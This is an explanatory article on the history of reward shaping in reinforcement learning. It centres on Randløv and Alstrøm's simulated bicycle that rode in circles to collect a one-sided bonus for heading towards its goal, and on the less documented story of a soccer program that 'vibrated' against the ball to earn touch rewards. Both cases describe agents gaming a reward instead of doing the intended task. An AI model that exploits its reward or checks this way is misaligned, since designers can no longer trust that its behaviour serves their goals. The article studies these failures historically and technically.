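# Reward shaping loops in 1990s reinforcement learning and the origin of potential-based shaping

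## What is reward shaping, and why did researchers use it?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer uses prior knowledge of a task to add rewards for steps that seem to lead towards a solution, so that the program can start learning before it has succeeded. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* distinguishes these added rewards from a problem's natural reward, such as a win or loss in a game or a profit in finance.

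The word "shaping" comes from animal training. Researchers applied the idea to robots and simulated machines in the 1980s and 1990s, and it often sped up learning considerably. But some programs learned to repeat whatever movement earned the extra reward instead of finishing the task. In Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), for example, a simulated bicycle rode in circles. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem about which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged.

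### States, actions and values

*Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) clearly describes the few standard parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The *agent*, the program that makes the choices, is always in some *state* s, such as a position in a maze. When it takes an *action* a, the environment moves it to a next state s′. Chance may affect the move, so the description includes *transition probabilities*, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent also receives a *task reward* R(s, a, s′) for the move. This number defines what the agent should achieve and is its only information about what its designer wants.

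Researchers call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to the best choice, so the agent can ignore how it got there.

Rewards may arrive many steps apart, and the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, settles how much the delay matters. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If the rewards along a run are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent's total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

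A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its *value function* gives the expected total discounted reward from each state for an agent that follows the rule. A *Q-value* is the same quantity for a state and a first action: take a in s, then follow the policy from there on. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected total reward from every state, and its Q-values, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

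Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum over all actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the largest Q*(s, a) in that state.

An agent with a correct table of Q*-values would have nothing left to work out. It would look up its state and take the action with the largest entry. But it starts out knowing neither P nor R, and has to estimate the table from experience. A common method, Q-learning, fills the table with zeros (or other guesses) and corrects one entry after every step:

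Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.1. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest step. Each update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the new one.

### Why a reward at the goal teaches slowly

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of eleven cells numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0 and can step left or right; if it steps left from cell 0, it hits a wall and stays in place. Entering cell 10 earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns nothing. Cell 10 is an *absorbing state*, which the agent cannot leave and which gives no further reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The optimal policy is to walk right. Under this policy, cell 9 has value 1, cell 8 has value 0.9, and cell 0 has value 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

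A new agent starts with a table of zeros, so it has no reason to prefer right to left. If it flips a coin at each step, it takes 110 steps on average to reach a goal ten steps away, and 420 to reach one twenty steps away. The chance that its first ten steps lead straight to the nearer goal is 1 in 1,024.

The agent learns very little the first time it reaches the goal. With α = 0.1, the last step raises the entry for "right in cell 9" from 0 to 0.1, and every other entry is still zero. In the next run, the first step from cell 8 to cell 9 raises the entry for "right in cell 8" to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, but the correct value is 0.9. Values spread slowly backwards from the goal, so for some time the agent keeps choosing at random in cell 0.

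Reinforcement learning researchers call the underlying difficulty the *temporal credit assignment problem*. The agent has to work out which of many earlier decisions deserve credit for a late reward. The corridor is a mild case. Laud and DeJong (2003) point out in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* that the number of states the agent can reach, and of rewards that might bear on a decision, grows exponentially with the delay. Where rewards vary by chance, the agent must also repeat the same choices many times before it can trust an average. Real tasks also have far more than eleven states, because a state is typically described by a list of features and the number of states grows exponentially with the length of that list.

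Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right. The agent's first step right from cell 0 raises that entry to 0.01, so after a single move its estimates favor the correct direction. Shaping is attractive because it gives the designer, who already knew the goal lay to the right, an easy way to pass that knowledge on to the agent.

### From Skinner's pigeons to robots

The psychologist B. F. Skinner had met the same problem with animals. A pigeon that never pecks a particular spot on the wall never earns food for pecking it. Skinner first fed the bird for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving towards it, and finally only for touching it with its beak. Psychologists call this the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response. According to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, a 2020 paper, the word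 "shaping" first appeared in Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals", although descriptions of the procedure are older.

Skinner withdrew each reward once the pigeon had learned the behavior it was meant to teach, so a pigeon that kept making half-turns would soon have stopped getting food. Shaping rewards for machines, as Laud and DeJong note, are often static. The designer fixes them before learning begins, and the agent can keep collecting them indefinitely.

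Early researchers who worked with machines borrowed the idea of gradual approach without adding any rewards. *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, 1985) used a standard control problem in which a cart with a pole hinged to it runs on a short track. Fifty times a second, a learning program pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force to keep the pole up and the cart on the track. The program gets feedback only when it fails, either because the pole falls or because the cart hits a stop. A trial counted as a success if it lasted 10,000 steps, a little over three minutes, without failure.

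They found that training first on an easier version of the task could reduce the total number of failures. A pole two-thirds the usual length and mass is harder to balance, and programs that learned with it from scratch failed 119 times on average. Programs that started with the full-size pole failed 67 times while mastering it and only 6 more times after the switch, for a total of 73. The reduction was larger when the track length was varied. Programs failed more than 250 times when they learned on a 2-metre track from the start, but 82 times in total when they started on a 4.8-metre track that was shortened in stages.

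Training with a light pole first did not always reduce the total number of failures. For a pole ten times heavier, learning from scratch took 86 failures. Learning with the light pole took 68, and adapting to the heavy one took another 20, for a total of 88. Starting with the light pole therefore helped only if the program had to learn that pole anyway.

These runs all changed the physics and kept the penalty for failure fixed. In a last experiment, Selfridge and colleagues changed the reward instead. They wanted the program to balance the pole while avoiding the region within one degree of vertical, so they added a penalty for being there, a tenth the size of the penalty for failure. The share of time the pole spent in that region fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty lowered the share further, but the program then failed to balance more often, because the penalty for hitting the stops was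 now smaller relative to the new one. The new penalty was not strictly a shaping reward, since avoiding the vertical was an added requirement and did not help with balancing. But the experiment was an early measurement of how a program that maximises a sum trades one term against another at whatever rate the designer's numbers imply, which later caused trouble.

About a decade later, Maja Mataric trained robots with a method much closer to what is now called reward shaping. *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, her 1994 MIT report, describes groups of up to four wheeled robots that learned to collect pucks and carry them to a home area. Each robot had to learn which of four ready-made behaviours (wandering, homing, dispersing and resting) to use in each of 16 conditions, such as "carrying a puck, away from home, another robot nearby". Mataric rewarded the robots for events such as grasping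 a puck and dropping it at home, and punished them for dropping it elsewhere. She also added two *progress estimators*, functions that gave feedback while a behaviour was still running. Once a robot had grasped a puck, the homing estimator rewarded it for every decrease in its distance from home and punished it for every increase. The other estimator rewarded a robot for moving away from a neighbour that had come too close.

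Researchers used reward shaping partly to reduce the effect of lucky accidents on learning. A robot carrying a puck may wander into the home area by chance, and a reward on arrival then wrongly reinforces wandering. Regular rewards for moving closer to home outweigh the occasional reward for arriving by chance.

Mataric compared three set-ups, with twenty 15-minute trials of each. Q-learning with a single reward for delivering a puck learned at most a third of the correct policy. Rewards for several events brought this to around 60%, and with the progress estimators the robots learned at least two-thirds. This ranking fits the argument for frequent feedback, but the trials do not isolate the effect of feedback frequency. Only the first set-up used Q-learning, while the other two summed the rewards for each pairing of condition and behaviour without estimating later rewards. The progress estimators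 also cut short any behaviour that was making no progress, in addition to providing rewards. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, Mataric (1996) describes the same approach with a second task, in which two six-legged robots had to push a long box towards a light together.

The name "robot shaping" comes from Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti. In *Robot shaping* (1994), they connected simulated and real robots to Alecsys, a system that learns a set of condition-and-action rules. A separate reinforcement program evaluated the robot's behaviour and constantly delivered rewards and punishments. They got the best results when both the controller's architecture and the order of training matched the structure of the behaviour.

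Shalizi gives the example of a robot that has to follow lights when it is quiet and hide as soon as there is a loud noise. Dorigo and Colombetti would train one module to follow lights and another to hide, then train a coordinator to choose between them. Each module could ignore the inputs that mattered only to the other, which made the search much smaller. Rewarding only the overall result would have been less work for the designer, but Shalizi explains that they avoided it because of the credit assignment problem. Dorigo reports in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse* that similar guidance reduced the number of cycles a small physical robot needed to learn to approach a light.

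Dorigo and Colombetti changed both the order of the lessons and the reward. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, which they co-wrote with Urzelai, Floreano and colleagues, treats the reinforcement program as a high-level specification of the desired behaviour, so there is no separate task reward to add it to or compare it with. They write that when a trained robot misbehaves, either it has failed to learn what its trainers taught, or it has learned correctly and they taught the wrong thing. Only a separate assessment of the finished behaviour can distinguish these cases.

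Other work of the period was closer to Skinner. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot with innate sequences of actions. A trainer gradually changed these into new sequences by giving well-timed rewards.

### Easier tasks and extra rewards

By the late 1990s, "shaping" referred to two practices that had a common origin but were otherwise quite different. One is a curriculum, in which the agent learns an easier task before the real one. Training on the easier task may waste time, as with the heavy pole, but the last stage uses the real task and its own reward, so the agent ends up maximising what the designer asked for. The other practice leaves the task as it is and adds rewards, and the agent maximises the sum of the original and added rewards throughout training. The two can be combined. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris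 and Barto (2005) had agents practise on relatively easy tasks to learn a predictor of intermediate rewards, which then sped up learning on harder ones.

Only the practice of adding rewards goes by the name *reward shaping*, and its notation is short. Write F(s, a, s′) for the *shaping reward*, the extra amount that comes with a move from s to s′ under action a. The agent then learns from

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

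with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as before. The designer still cares about R alone. F is there to help the agent find a good policy sooner, and it has no say in what counts as good.

However, the agent cannot tell the two apart, because it receives one number per step and maximises the total. As Laud and DeJong put it, adding F changes the decision process the agent has to solve, though it need not change the optimal policy. Researchers knew before 1998 that a bad hint could do harm. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) added a trainer's immediate rewards to the delayed reward of ordinary Q-learning, in a grid world where a simulated robot had to reach a target. They designed two algorithms to cope with a trainer whose advice was locally wrong.

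That remedy is for bad advice. It doesn't settle whether advice that looks sensible at every step can still produce the wrong behaviour. In the notation above, the question is whether a policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. In the corridor it is, because a bonus of 0.1 for each step right leaves "walk right" the best choice in every cell. But this depends on the size of the bonus, and the definition of R′ doesn't guarantee it.

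## Why did the bicycle agent ride in circles?

Jette Randløv was a doctoral student in Preben Alstrøm's reinforcement learning group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. She and Alstrøm wanted their agent to learn to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A penalty for falling was enough to teach it to balance. The agent started riding in circles during the second task, when they rewarded it for driving towards the goal.

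### The bicycle and its rider

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), a Danish magazine article by Randløv (1998), describes the model as a simulation of a real bicycle with one simplification, a vertical front fork. This made the equations of motion easier to derive but the agent's task harder. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) explains that a real fork, unlike a vertical one, normally turns around a line that passes below the hub of the front wheel and above the point where the wheel touches the ground, which helps to keep the bicycle stable.

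A later paper, Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, summarises the balancing task. At every time step the agent received the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's tilt from the vertical. It received no information about its position or heading, neither of which it needed in order to balance.

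The agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the centre of mass to one side. With three settings for each, it had nine possible actions. Randløv included the shift in the centre of mass because cyclists at a good speed often turn by leaning slightly into the bend, without deliberately turning the handlebars. The agent could not pedal or brake.

The agent received a reward of −1 if the bicycle fell and 0 at every other step. It counted as having mastered the task once it stayed up for 1,000 seconds, in which it rode 2.8 kilometres at about 10 kilometres an hour. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan later used the same simulator in *PEGASUS*, where a tilt of more than 12 degrees counted as a fall.

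The penalty gave the agent very little information. Suppose it turns the handlebars slightly to the right and the bicycle falls at once. Perhaps it should have kept them straight or turned them much harder, but the penalty is −1 in either case. The agent also faces the credit assignment problem. If it turns the handlebars one way, then the other, then back, and only then falls, any of the three moves could have caused the fall.

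### How Sarsa(λ) spreads the blame

Randløv and Alstrøm trained the agent with Sarsa(λ), a method closely related to the Q-learning described above. "Sarsa" stands for the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update. The λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how far back in time each update reaches.

Like Q-learning, the method keeps a table of Q-values. It also keeps a second table of *eligibility traces*, written e(s, a), which record how recently the agent took each action in each state. All traces start at zero, and each step of a ride goes as follows:

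1. In state s, the agent takes action a, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′.
2. It chooses its next action a′, normally the one with the highest Q-value in s′.
3. It computes the error δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).
4. It sets the trace e(s, a) to 1.
5. It adds α × δ × e to every entry in the Q-table, using that entry's own trace.
6. It multiplies every trace by γλ, so that all of them fade a little.

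In the third step, Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action the agent has chosen in the next state, whereas Q-learning uses the highest Q-value there, whatever the agent does. Sarsa's estimates therefore describe the agent's current behaviour, including exploratory actions that turn out badly.

The traces make the larger difference. For the bicycle, Randløv gives α = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so each trace shrinks by a factor of 0.9405 per step and halves in about 11 steps. If the agent's Q-table is still all zeros when the bicycle falls, the error δ is −1. The value of the last action drops to −0.5 and that of the one before it to −0.47. The value of an action from 11 steps earlier drops to about −0.25, and one from 50 steps earlier to about −0.02, provided the agent has not repeated that action in the same state since. One fall therefore changes the entry for every recent decision, with the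 largest changes to the most recent, whereas the first arrival at the goal in the corridor changed only one entry.

This guess about which actions caused the fall will often be wrong. If a rider makes a bad mistake and then two good attempts to recover, the values of the attempts fall more than the value of the mistake. Over many falls, though, the values of the good attempts rise again because those actions also occur in rides that continue.

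Randløv stored the values in a look-up table, which requires dividing continuous quantities such as the tilt into intervals. All tilts within an interval share an entry, so the agent can apply what it learned from one fall to similar situations.

Balancing also suits this kind of learning because failure comes quickly. In one run that Randløv plotted, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres, which takes two and a half seconds at the bicycle's speed. Unlike in the corridor, the agent didn't have to wander to find its first informative reward. If the table starts at zero, an untried action looks better than any action that has led to a fall, so the agent keeps trying new actions until it finds a way to stay up.

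### Five hundred falls or 1,700?

Accounts of how long the agent took to learn to balance differ by a factor of three or more. In the Danish article, Randløv reports a mean learning time of about 500 rides, based on a learning curve averaged over 40 agents. She stopped training when an agent could balance for 1,000 seconds. Cook gives a figure of 1,700 practice rides, citing the 1998 conference paper. He also writes that even the best methods in that paper took thousands of rides to learn not to fall.

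Cook does not say which method or measure of success the 1,700 refers to, so the two figures can't be reconciled with certainty. They probably describe different sets of runs. The Danish article dates from January 1998 and covers work done the year before. The conference paper came out later and, according to Cook, compared several learning methods. An average over agents can also be much lower than the time the slowest agents need.

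Learning times on this bicycle were sensitive to the method. In the macro-actions paper, Randløv gave the agent a second set of values, which scored each action according to the action before it. If turning left after leaning left had often worked out well, the agent became more inclined to do it again, whatever the state. Adding a small amount of these values to the ordinary Q-values roughly halved the learning time, but adding too much slowed learning down. The learning times, each averaged over 200 runs, are plotted on a scale from 500 to 2,500. An estimate of several hundred to a few thousand falls is therefore safer than either 500 or 1,700.

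### A goal one kilometre away

The penalty for falling did not favour a straight line, so an agent that had learned to balance did not necessarily ride in any particular direction. Randløv's map of one agent's practice rides covers three quarters of a kilometre from top to bottom, although a successful ride was 2.8 kilometres long. Unless the map was extremely wide, the bicycle must have curved a good deal.

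The second task put the goal 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). The agent had to balance and navigate at the same time, and it would have learned almost nothing from a reward at the goal. At 2.8 metres per second, even a straight ride takes six minutes. If the agent made only ten decisions a second and kept the discount factor of 0.99 from the balancing task, a reward at the goal would be worth less than a millionth of a billionth of its undiscounted value at the start of the ride.

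In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent whenever it headed for the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They comment that this behaviour was "actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 theorem.

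The quoted passage gives no formula for the reward and no figure for the size of the bonus, but the flaw doesn't depend on either. Suppose the agent received a bonus for each metre it moved closer to the goal. On a circle with a 20-metre radius, it gets about 40 metres closer during one half of the lap and about 40 metres further away during the other half. After 45 seconds it is back where it began, with a bonus for 40 metres of progress and no deduction for moving away. On a circle with a 50-metre radius, it receives a bonus for 100 metres of progress every 112 seconds. If the bonus was instead a fixed amount for each step towards the goal, the agent received it on about half the steps of any lap.

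Such a lap is a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of moves that returns the agent to its starting state with a net gain in reward. The agent can repeat it for as long as it stays upright. If the agent had lost as much reward for each metre it moved away from the goal as it gained for each metre it moved closer, the rewards over each lap would have summed to zero before discounting.

This explains why circling earned reward, but not why the agent preferred it to riding straight at the goal, which earned reward faster while it lasted. If the bonus was proportional to the metres gained toward the goal, a straight ride earned π times as much per second as a circle, because a lap is π times as long as its diameter. If the bonus was fixed for each step toward the goal, a straight ride earned about twice as much. But circling can go on indefinitely, and whether that made it the optimal policy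 depends on the discount factor and the reward at the goal. An agent can also settle into a suboptimal behaviour if the better one is hard to find.

### Why a circle is easy to ride

Straight riding was probably hard to find on this bicycle. A bicycle that leans to one side will fall unless it turns to that side. If it turns at the right rate, the lean and the turn balance each other, and it can go on round the same circle. Physics Today gives the relation as

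R = v² / (g sin A)

where R is the radius of the circle, v the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and A the angle of lean. In the magazine's own example, a bicycle that leans by 0.1 radians (just under 6 degrees) at 4 metres per second needs a circle with a radius of 16 metres.

At 2.8 metres per second, a bicycle leans 2.3 degrees when riding a circle with a radius of 20 metres, and 0.9 degrees when the radius is 50 metres. Both angles are far below the 12 degrees that counted as a fall in Ng and Jordan's version. A 12-degree lean at that speed would produce a circle with a radius of less than 4 metres. The agent could therefore ride its circles by holding a slight, steady lean, which is close to what it had already learned to do in the balancing task.

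Heading for a particular place takes more skill. Cook found this out by trying to ride a simulated bicycle with a keyboard. To turn right, he had to push the handlebars to the left, which moved the wheels out to the left and made the bicycle lean to the right. Only then could it turn right. Real bicycles work the same way, though Cook first thought this was a bug in the simulator. To correct its course, a learner must therefore first steer in the wrong direction and upset its own balance, and it falls if it misjudges the correction. By circling, the agent avoided most of that risk and still collected the bonus for half of every lap.

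This part of the explanation is an inference from the mechanics. The one-sided bonus is the part that Randløv and Alstrøm themselves reported.

### Separating balance from steering

They described the one-sided bonus as part of their first experiments, so they presumably used a different one later. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation*, they also used two separate neural networks, one to keep the bicycle upright and one to steer it towards the target. With this arrangement, the agent could ride to a goal 1,000 metres away.

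An argument in Randløv's macro-actions paper suits such a division. When the bicycle is about to fall, its position relative to the goal doesn't matter, and information about it may distract the agent from regaining balance. A learner with a single table has to discover this separately for every position. Learning to recover from a left lean while facing the goal doesn't help it recover from the same lean while facing away. A balancing network that never receives the position can apply the same recovery in both cases.

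Splitting balancing and steering between two networks could not have stopped the circling without a change in the reward. A steering network that is rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalized for moving away has the same incentive to circle as a single learner, and a good balancing network would only let it circle for longer.

Randløv and Alstrøm also stress in their abstract that their reinforcement function is independent of the task the agent is trying to learn. They probably mean that they used one reward function throughout, whereas Skinner changed which behavior he rewarded with food as the pigeon improved.

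The repaired agent still rode badly. Cook writes that it needed thousands of further rides to learn to head for a goal, and even then had "a rather drunken behavior at best". He was presenting a rival controller, so he had a reason to dwell on the earlier one's weaknesses. But he also calls the paper a nice one, and his own attempts to train a bicycle controller with rewards went no better.

### Cook's stunts and swoops

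Cook's attempts are useful because they rule out slow learning as an explanation. He gave his controller access to the simulator. At each instant, it simulated pushing the handlebars left, pushing them right and leaving them alone. After that first instant, each simulation left the handlebars untouched until the bicycle crashed. The controller then carried out the action with the best outcome, by whatever measure Cook had chosen, and started again. It did not learn, so its behaviour depended on the measure and on how far ahead it could compare outcomes.

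When Cook rewarded staying upright, the bicycle slowed almost to a standstill and kept its balance with stunts such as spinning the handlebars round and round, which was possible because the simulated bicycle had no cables to twist. Randløv and Alstrøm had used much the same measure without this result, but their agent could not slow down. Cook then rewarded speed, and the bicycle swooped from side to side because each swoop made it briefly faster. When he rewarded riding in a straight line, it rode straight but fell over right away, since staying up would have meant leaving the line.

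A weighted combination might have worked, but Cook remarks that the question then becomes how long people take to learn to program the controller, rather than how long the controller takes to learn to ride. His remark also fairly describes designing rewards for a bicycle. In the straight-line case, the controller crashed by following a measure that looked sensible, in part because it compared only one deliberate push at a time. This failure differs from riding in circles, where the agent exploited a bonus by repeating it.

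In the end Cook gave up on rewards and designed a controller by hand, based on what people said they were doing when they rode the simulated bicycle. It has two artificial neurons. The first compares the desired heading with the current one and works out how far the bicycle should lean:

desired lean = σ(c₁ × (desired heading − heading))

Here σ is a function that limits the result, so that the bicycle never tries to lean too far. The second neuron turns the desired lean into a push on the handlebars:

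torque = c₂ × (desired lean − lean) − c₃ × (rate of change of lean)

The designer sets the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃, and the controller is not very sensitive to their exact values. The controller could follow waypoints accurately enough to trace handwriting, and it was better at this than any of the people whose advice it was based on.

Cook's controller also separates steering from balance, but it connects them in a fixed order, in which the heading determines the lean and the lean determines the push. The designer knew from human experience that a cyclist steers by leaning and built this into the two-neuron controller, so it needed no practice rides. The 1998 agent had to learn this through repeated falls. Comparing their learning times is therefore a little unfair.

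### Later learners

In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, Randløv (2000) turned to changing the task itself, as Selfridge, Sutton and Barto had done with poles and tracks.

Ng and Jordan kept the extra rewards and changed the learning method. *PEGASUS* uses policy search, which tests a family of possible policies in simulation and looks for the one with the best average result, rather than estimating the value of each action in each state. Chance normally makes such comparisons unreliable, because a poor policy may happen to face easier conditions. Ng and Jordan therefore drew the random numbers in advance and tested every policy on the same set. In their bicycle experiment the goal was again a kilometre away, a fall brought a large negative reward, and shaping rewards were given for progress towards the goal. Ng had helped prove the 1999 theorem,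 so he knew the danger of shaping rewards and evidently still considered them useful.

Later researchers replaced the look-up table with deep neural networks. In *Toward Self-Driving Bicycles Using State-of-the-Art Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Choi, Le and colleagues (2019) used deep deterministic policy gradient. One network chooses an action, a second estimates its Q-value, and training adjusts the first network to raise the second one's estimate. The action can be any number within a range, so the agent is no longer limited to nine crude combinations. Their bicycle balanced stably and could travel to any specified location.

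*Path Following and Stabilisation* reports that Le and Chung, and Le and colleagues, trained bicycle learners using a single agent and no shaping. This is good evidence that the split between balancing and steering compensated for the limits of 1998 learning methods and that the task does not require it. It is weaker evidence about rewards, because "shaping" in that comparison refers to the two-network arrangement, and a single agent can still receive a reward full of hints.

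Recent bicycle learners do receive such rewards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller called CycleRL in a detailed simulator, for use on a real bicycle. Their reward combines terms for balance, speed and steering. They had to choose the weights carefully to keep the agent from settling on standing still, so the difficulty that Cook described persists in learners that no longer use a look-up table.

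*Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stunt-performing bicycle robot whose reward has more than ten terms. Several discourage behaviour such as rolling to one side, turning too fast or exceeding 2.5 metres per second. The term with the largest weight depends on how much the robot's distance from a goal point changes between steps. Moving away therefore reduces the reward as much as moving the same distance closer increases it, and the changes add up to zero over a closed lap.

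## How well documented is the soccer player that vibrated against the ball?

Accounts of the bicycle often include a second story, about a soccer player. Possession matters in soccer, so the player's trainers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as it could.

The soccer story is much less well documented than the story of the bicycle that rode in circles, which Randløv and Alstrøm reported themselves. It is short and plausible, and writers on AI have repeated it for years.

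### Who reported it

In *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a list on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong attributes the story to David Andre and Astro Teller, citing a "personal communication to Stuart Russell". Gwern Branwen gives the same two names in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that ends with a list of badly designed rewards, and says the story appeared in the 1999 paper that presented the theorem. Andre and Teller therefore seem to have told Russell the story, which he published in that paper with Ng and Harada.

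Scholars cite a "personal communication" when they learned something in conversation or by letter. The citation names the source of a claim but gives readers nothing to look up. The retellings of this case omit the size of the reward, the learning method, the length of training and whether the trainers ever fixed the problem.

Andre and Teller were well placed to see such behaviour. They built a soccer team for RoboCup-98, a robot soccer competition held in Paris in July 1998, a year before the theorem appeared. Andre and Russell both worked at Berkeley. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes the team in detail, and a longer version gives more of its scoring rules, but neither mentions vibrating.

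### Eleven evolved programs

Darwin United played in RoboCup's simulator league, so its players were programs in a simulated match. Andre and Teller produced them by genetic programming, which scores each member of a population of programs and makes new members from the better ones, either by exchanging pieces of code between them or by replacing a piece with random code. Here each member was a whole team, with eleven player programs and eight subroutines that all the players shared. Player 6, for example, usually exchanged code only with another team's player 6, which let the eleven programs develop different habits.

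A player's program ran every 100 milliseconds, using basic information such as the distance and direction of the ball to choose whether to turn, dash or kick. The program did not change during a match. The team's *fitness*, a score based on how it had played, determined its influence on the next generation. A reinforcement learner like the bicycle agent, by contrast, receives a reward at every step and adjusts its estimates as it goes.

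If the vibrating player belonged to this project, its "reward for touching the ball" must have been a term in the fitness score, which could still have created the same incentive. A kick in this simulator has a power and a direction, so a player could in principle tap the ball very softly ten times a second. If the score had counted touches, selection would have favoured programs that did this.

Andre and Teller wanted to show that a team could evolve from these basic actions, an approach Stone and Veloso had called futile. But random programs almost never score a goal, so a fitness measure based on goals alone would barely distinguish early teams. They therefore spent about two hours writing crude subroutines for running to the ball and kicking it, which evolution could modify. They also gave credit for steps towards good play, which is reward shaping, though not by that name.

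### The scoring list

Andre and Teller set out the rules most fully in the longer version. Lower scores are better throughout, and the items run from least to most important:

| Item | Value for each player | Size after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | Starts at 1. Once the player has moved and sees the ball closer than at the start, the value becomes the new distance divided by the initial one. | At most 0.001 |
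| Kicking the ball | Starts at 0.5. Falls as far as 0 if the player repeatedly kicks the ball and sees it roll just out of kicking range. Rises as far as 1 if the player repeatedly passes up chances to kick. | At most 0.01 |
| Sides | Near 0 if the ball spends most of the match by the opponents' goal, about 0.5 if it is usually near the midline, near 1 if it stays by the team's own goal. | At most 0.1 |
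| Being "alive" | 1, unless the player turns at least once and runs forward at least once, which brings it to 0. | At most 1 |
| Scoring a goal | −1 for each goal the team scores, for up to ten goals. | 1 to 10 |
| Winning | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss. | 10 to 40 |

Andre and Teller chose the scales so that each item would outweigh all the lesser ones combined, but this does not hold in extreme cases. A team that lost 11–10 would get 40 − 10 = 30 points from the last two items, the same as a team that drew 0–0, so their ranking would depend on the minor items. In ordinary matches, the result counts most, followed by the number of goals.

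They also arranged the matches in order of difficulty. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. It then faced "kicking posts", players that stood still and kicked the ball upfield whenever it came close. Teams that scored against the posts played Humboldt University's team, the 1997 champions, and those that scored against Humboldt then played each other. A team that failed at any stage got the worst possible score for every match it missed.

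### What the rules would do to a vibrating player

Suppose a player stands at the midline and taps the ball so gently that it never leaves kicking range. The player has already earned nearly all the credit for getting near the ball, and staying there earns no more. The taps earn no credit for kicking either, because that credit requires the ball to roll away. Their only benefit may be avoiding the penalty for passing up a kick.

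The rolling requirement would not stop a slower version of the same behaviour. A player could knock the ball just out of range, run after it, knock it back and repeat this for the whole match. It would get full credit for kicking without getting any nearer to a goal.

But that credit is limited, however many kicks the player makes. Going from the starting value of 0.5 to a perfect 0 improves the player's score by only 0.005 after scaling. If the team moved the ball from the midline to the opponents' goal and kept it there, the "sides" item would improve by about 0.05, ten times as much. A single goal improves the score by 1, which is 200 times the maximum credit for kicking. A bonus for every touch, as in the story, has no limit and can eventually outweigh a goal of any fixed value.

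The minor items matter most in the early generations, when no team can score even on an empty field. All the teams then get the same worst score for the later matches, so only the minor items of the first match separate them. If soft taps had counted as kicks at this stage, a vibrating player could have beaten one that ran about aimlessly, and its code would have spread. The rolling requirement prevents this early on, and the ordering of the items prevents it once teams learn to move the ball forward.

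Andre and Teller may have added the rolling requirement because they had watched a player vibrate against the ball, but they don't say so in either version of the paper. They explain the small items as a way to get the team started, and the ordering as a way to let it find its own style of play once it could score. The shorter published version leaves out the rolling requirement. It describes the kicking item only as encouraging kicks and penalising missed chances, and a vibrating player would do well under those terms alone.

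The finished team, Darwin United, had evidently learned to do more than touch the ball. Andre and Teller report that it won one match, lost one and drew one at RoboCup-98, and that 17 teams placed above it. It held the winner of its group to a draw with an offside trap that had evolved in the matches against Humboldt. If any of its ancestors vibrated against the ball, they did so before the competition, perhaps under an earlier scoring rule. The story could equally come from a separate experiment.

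### How the two cases compare

The evidence for the bicycle is considerably stronger. Randløv and Alstrøm described it under their own names in a conference paper about the experiment. They gave the radius of the circles and identified the flaw in the reward that explains the behaviour. Anyone who doubts the explanation can test it by building a similar simulator and rewarding progress toward the goal without penalising movement away from it. This is still only one report, but they had little reason to invent their own mistake.

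The evidence for the soccer player is a remark by Andre and Teller that a colleague put into print. Something of the kind probably happened, since both were working on simulated soccer at the time and could have corrected the published version. The remark does not establish how often the behaviour occurred, how large the bonus was or whether the player would have learned to score with more training.

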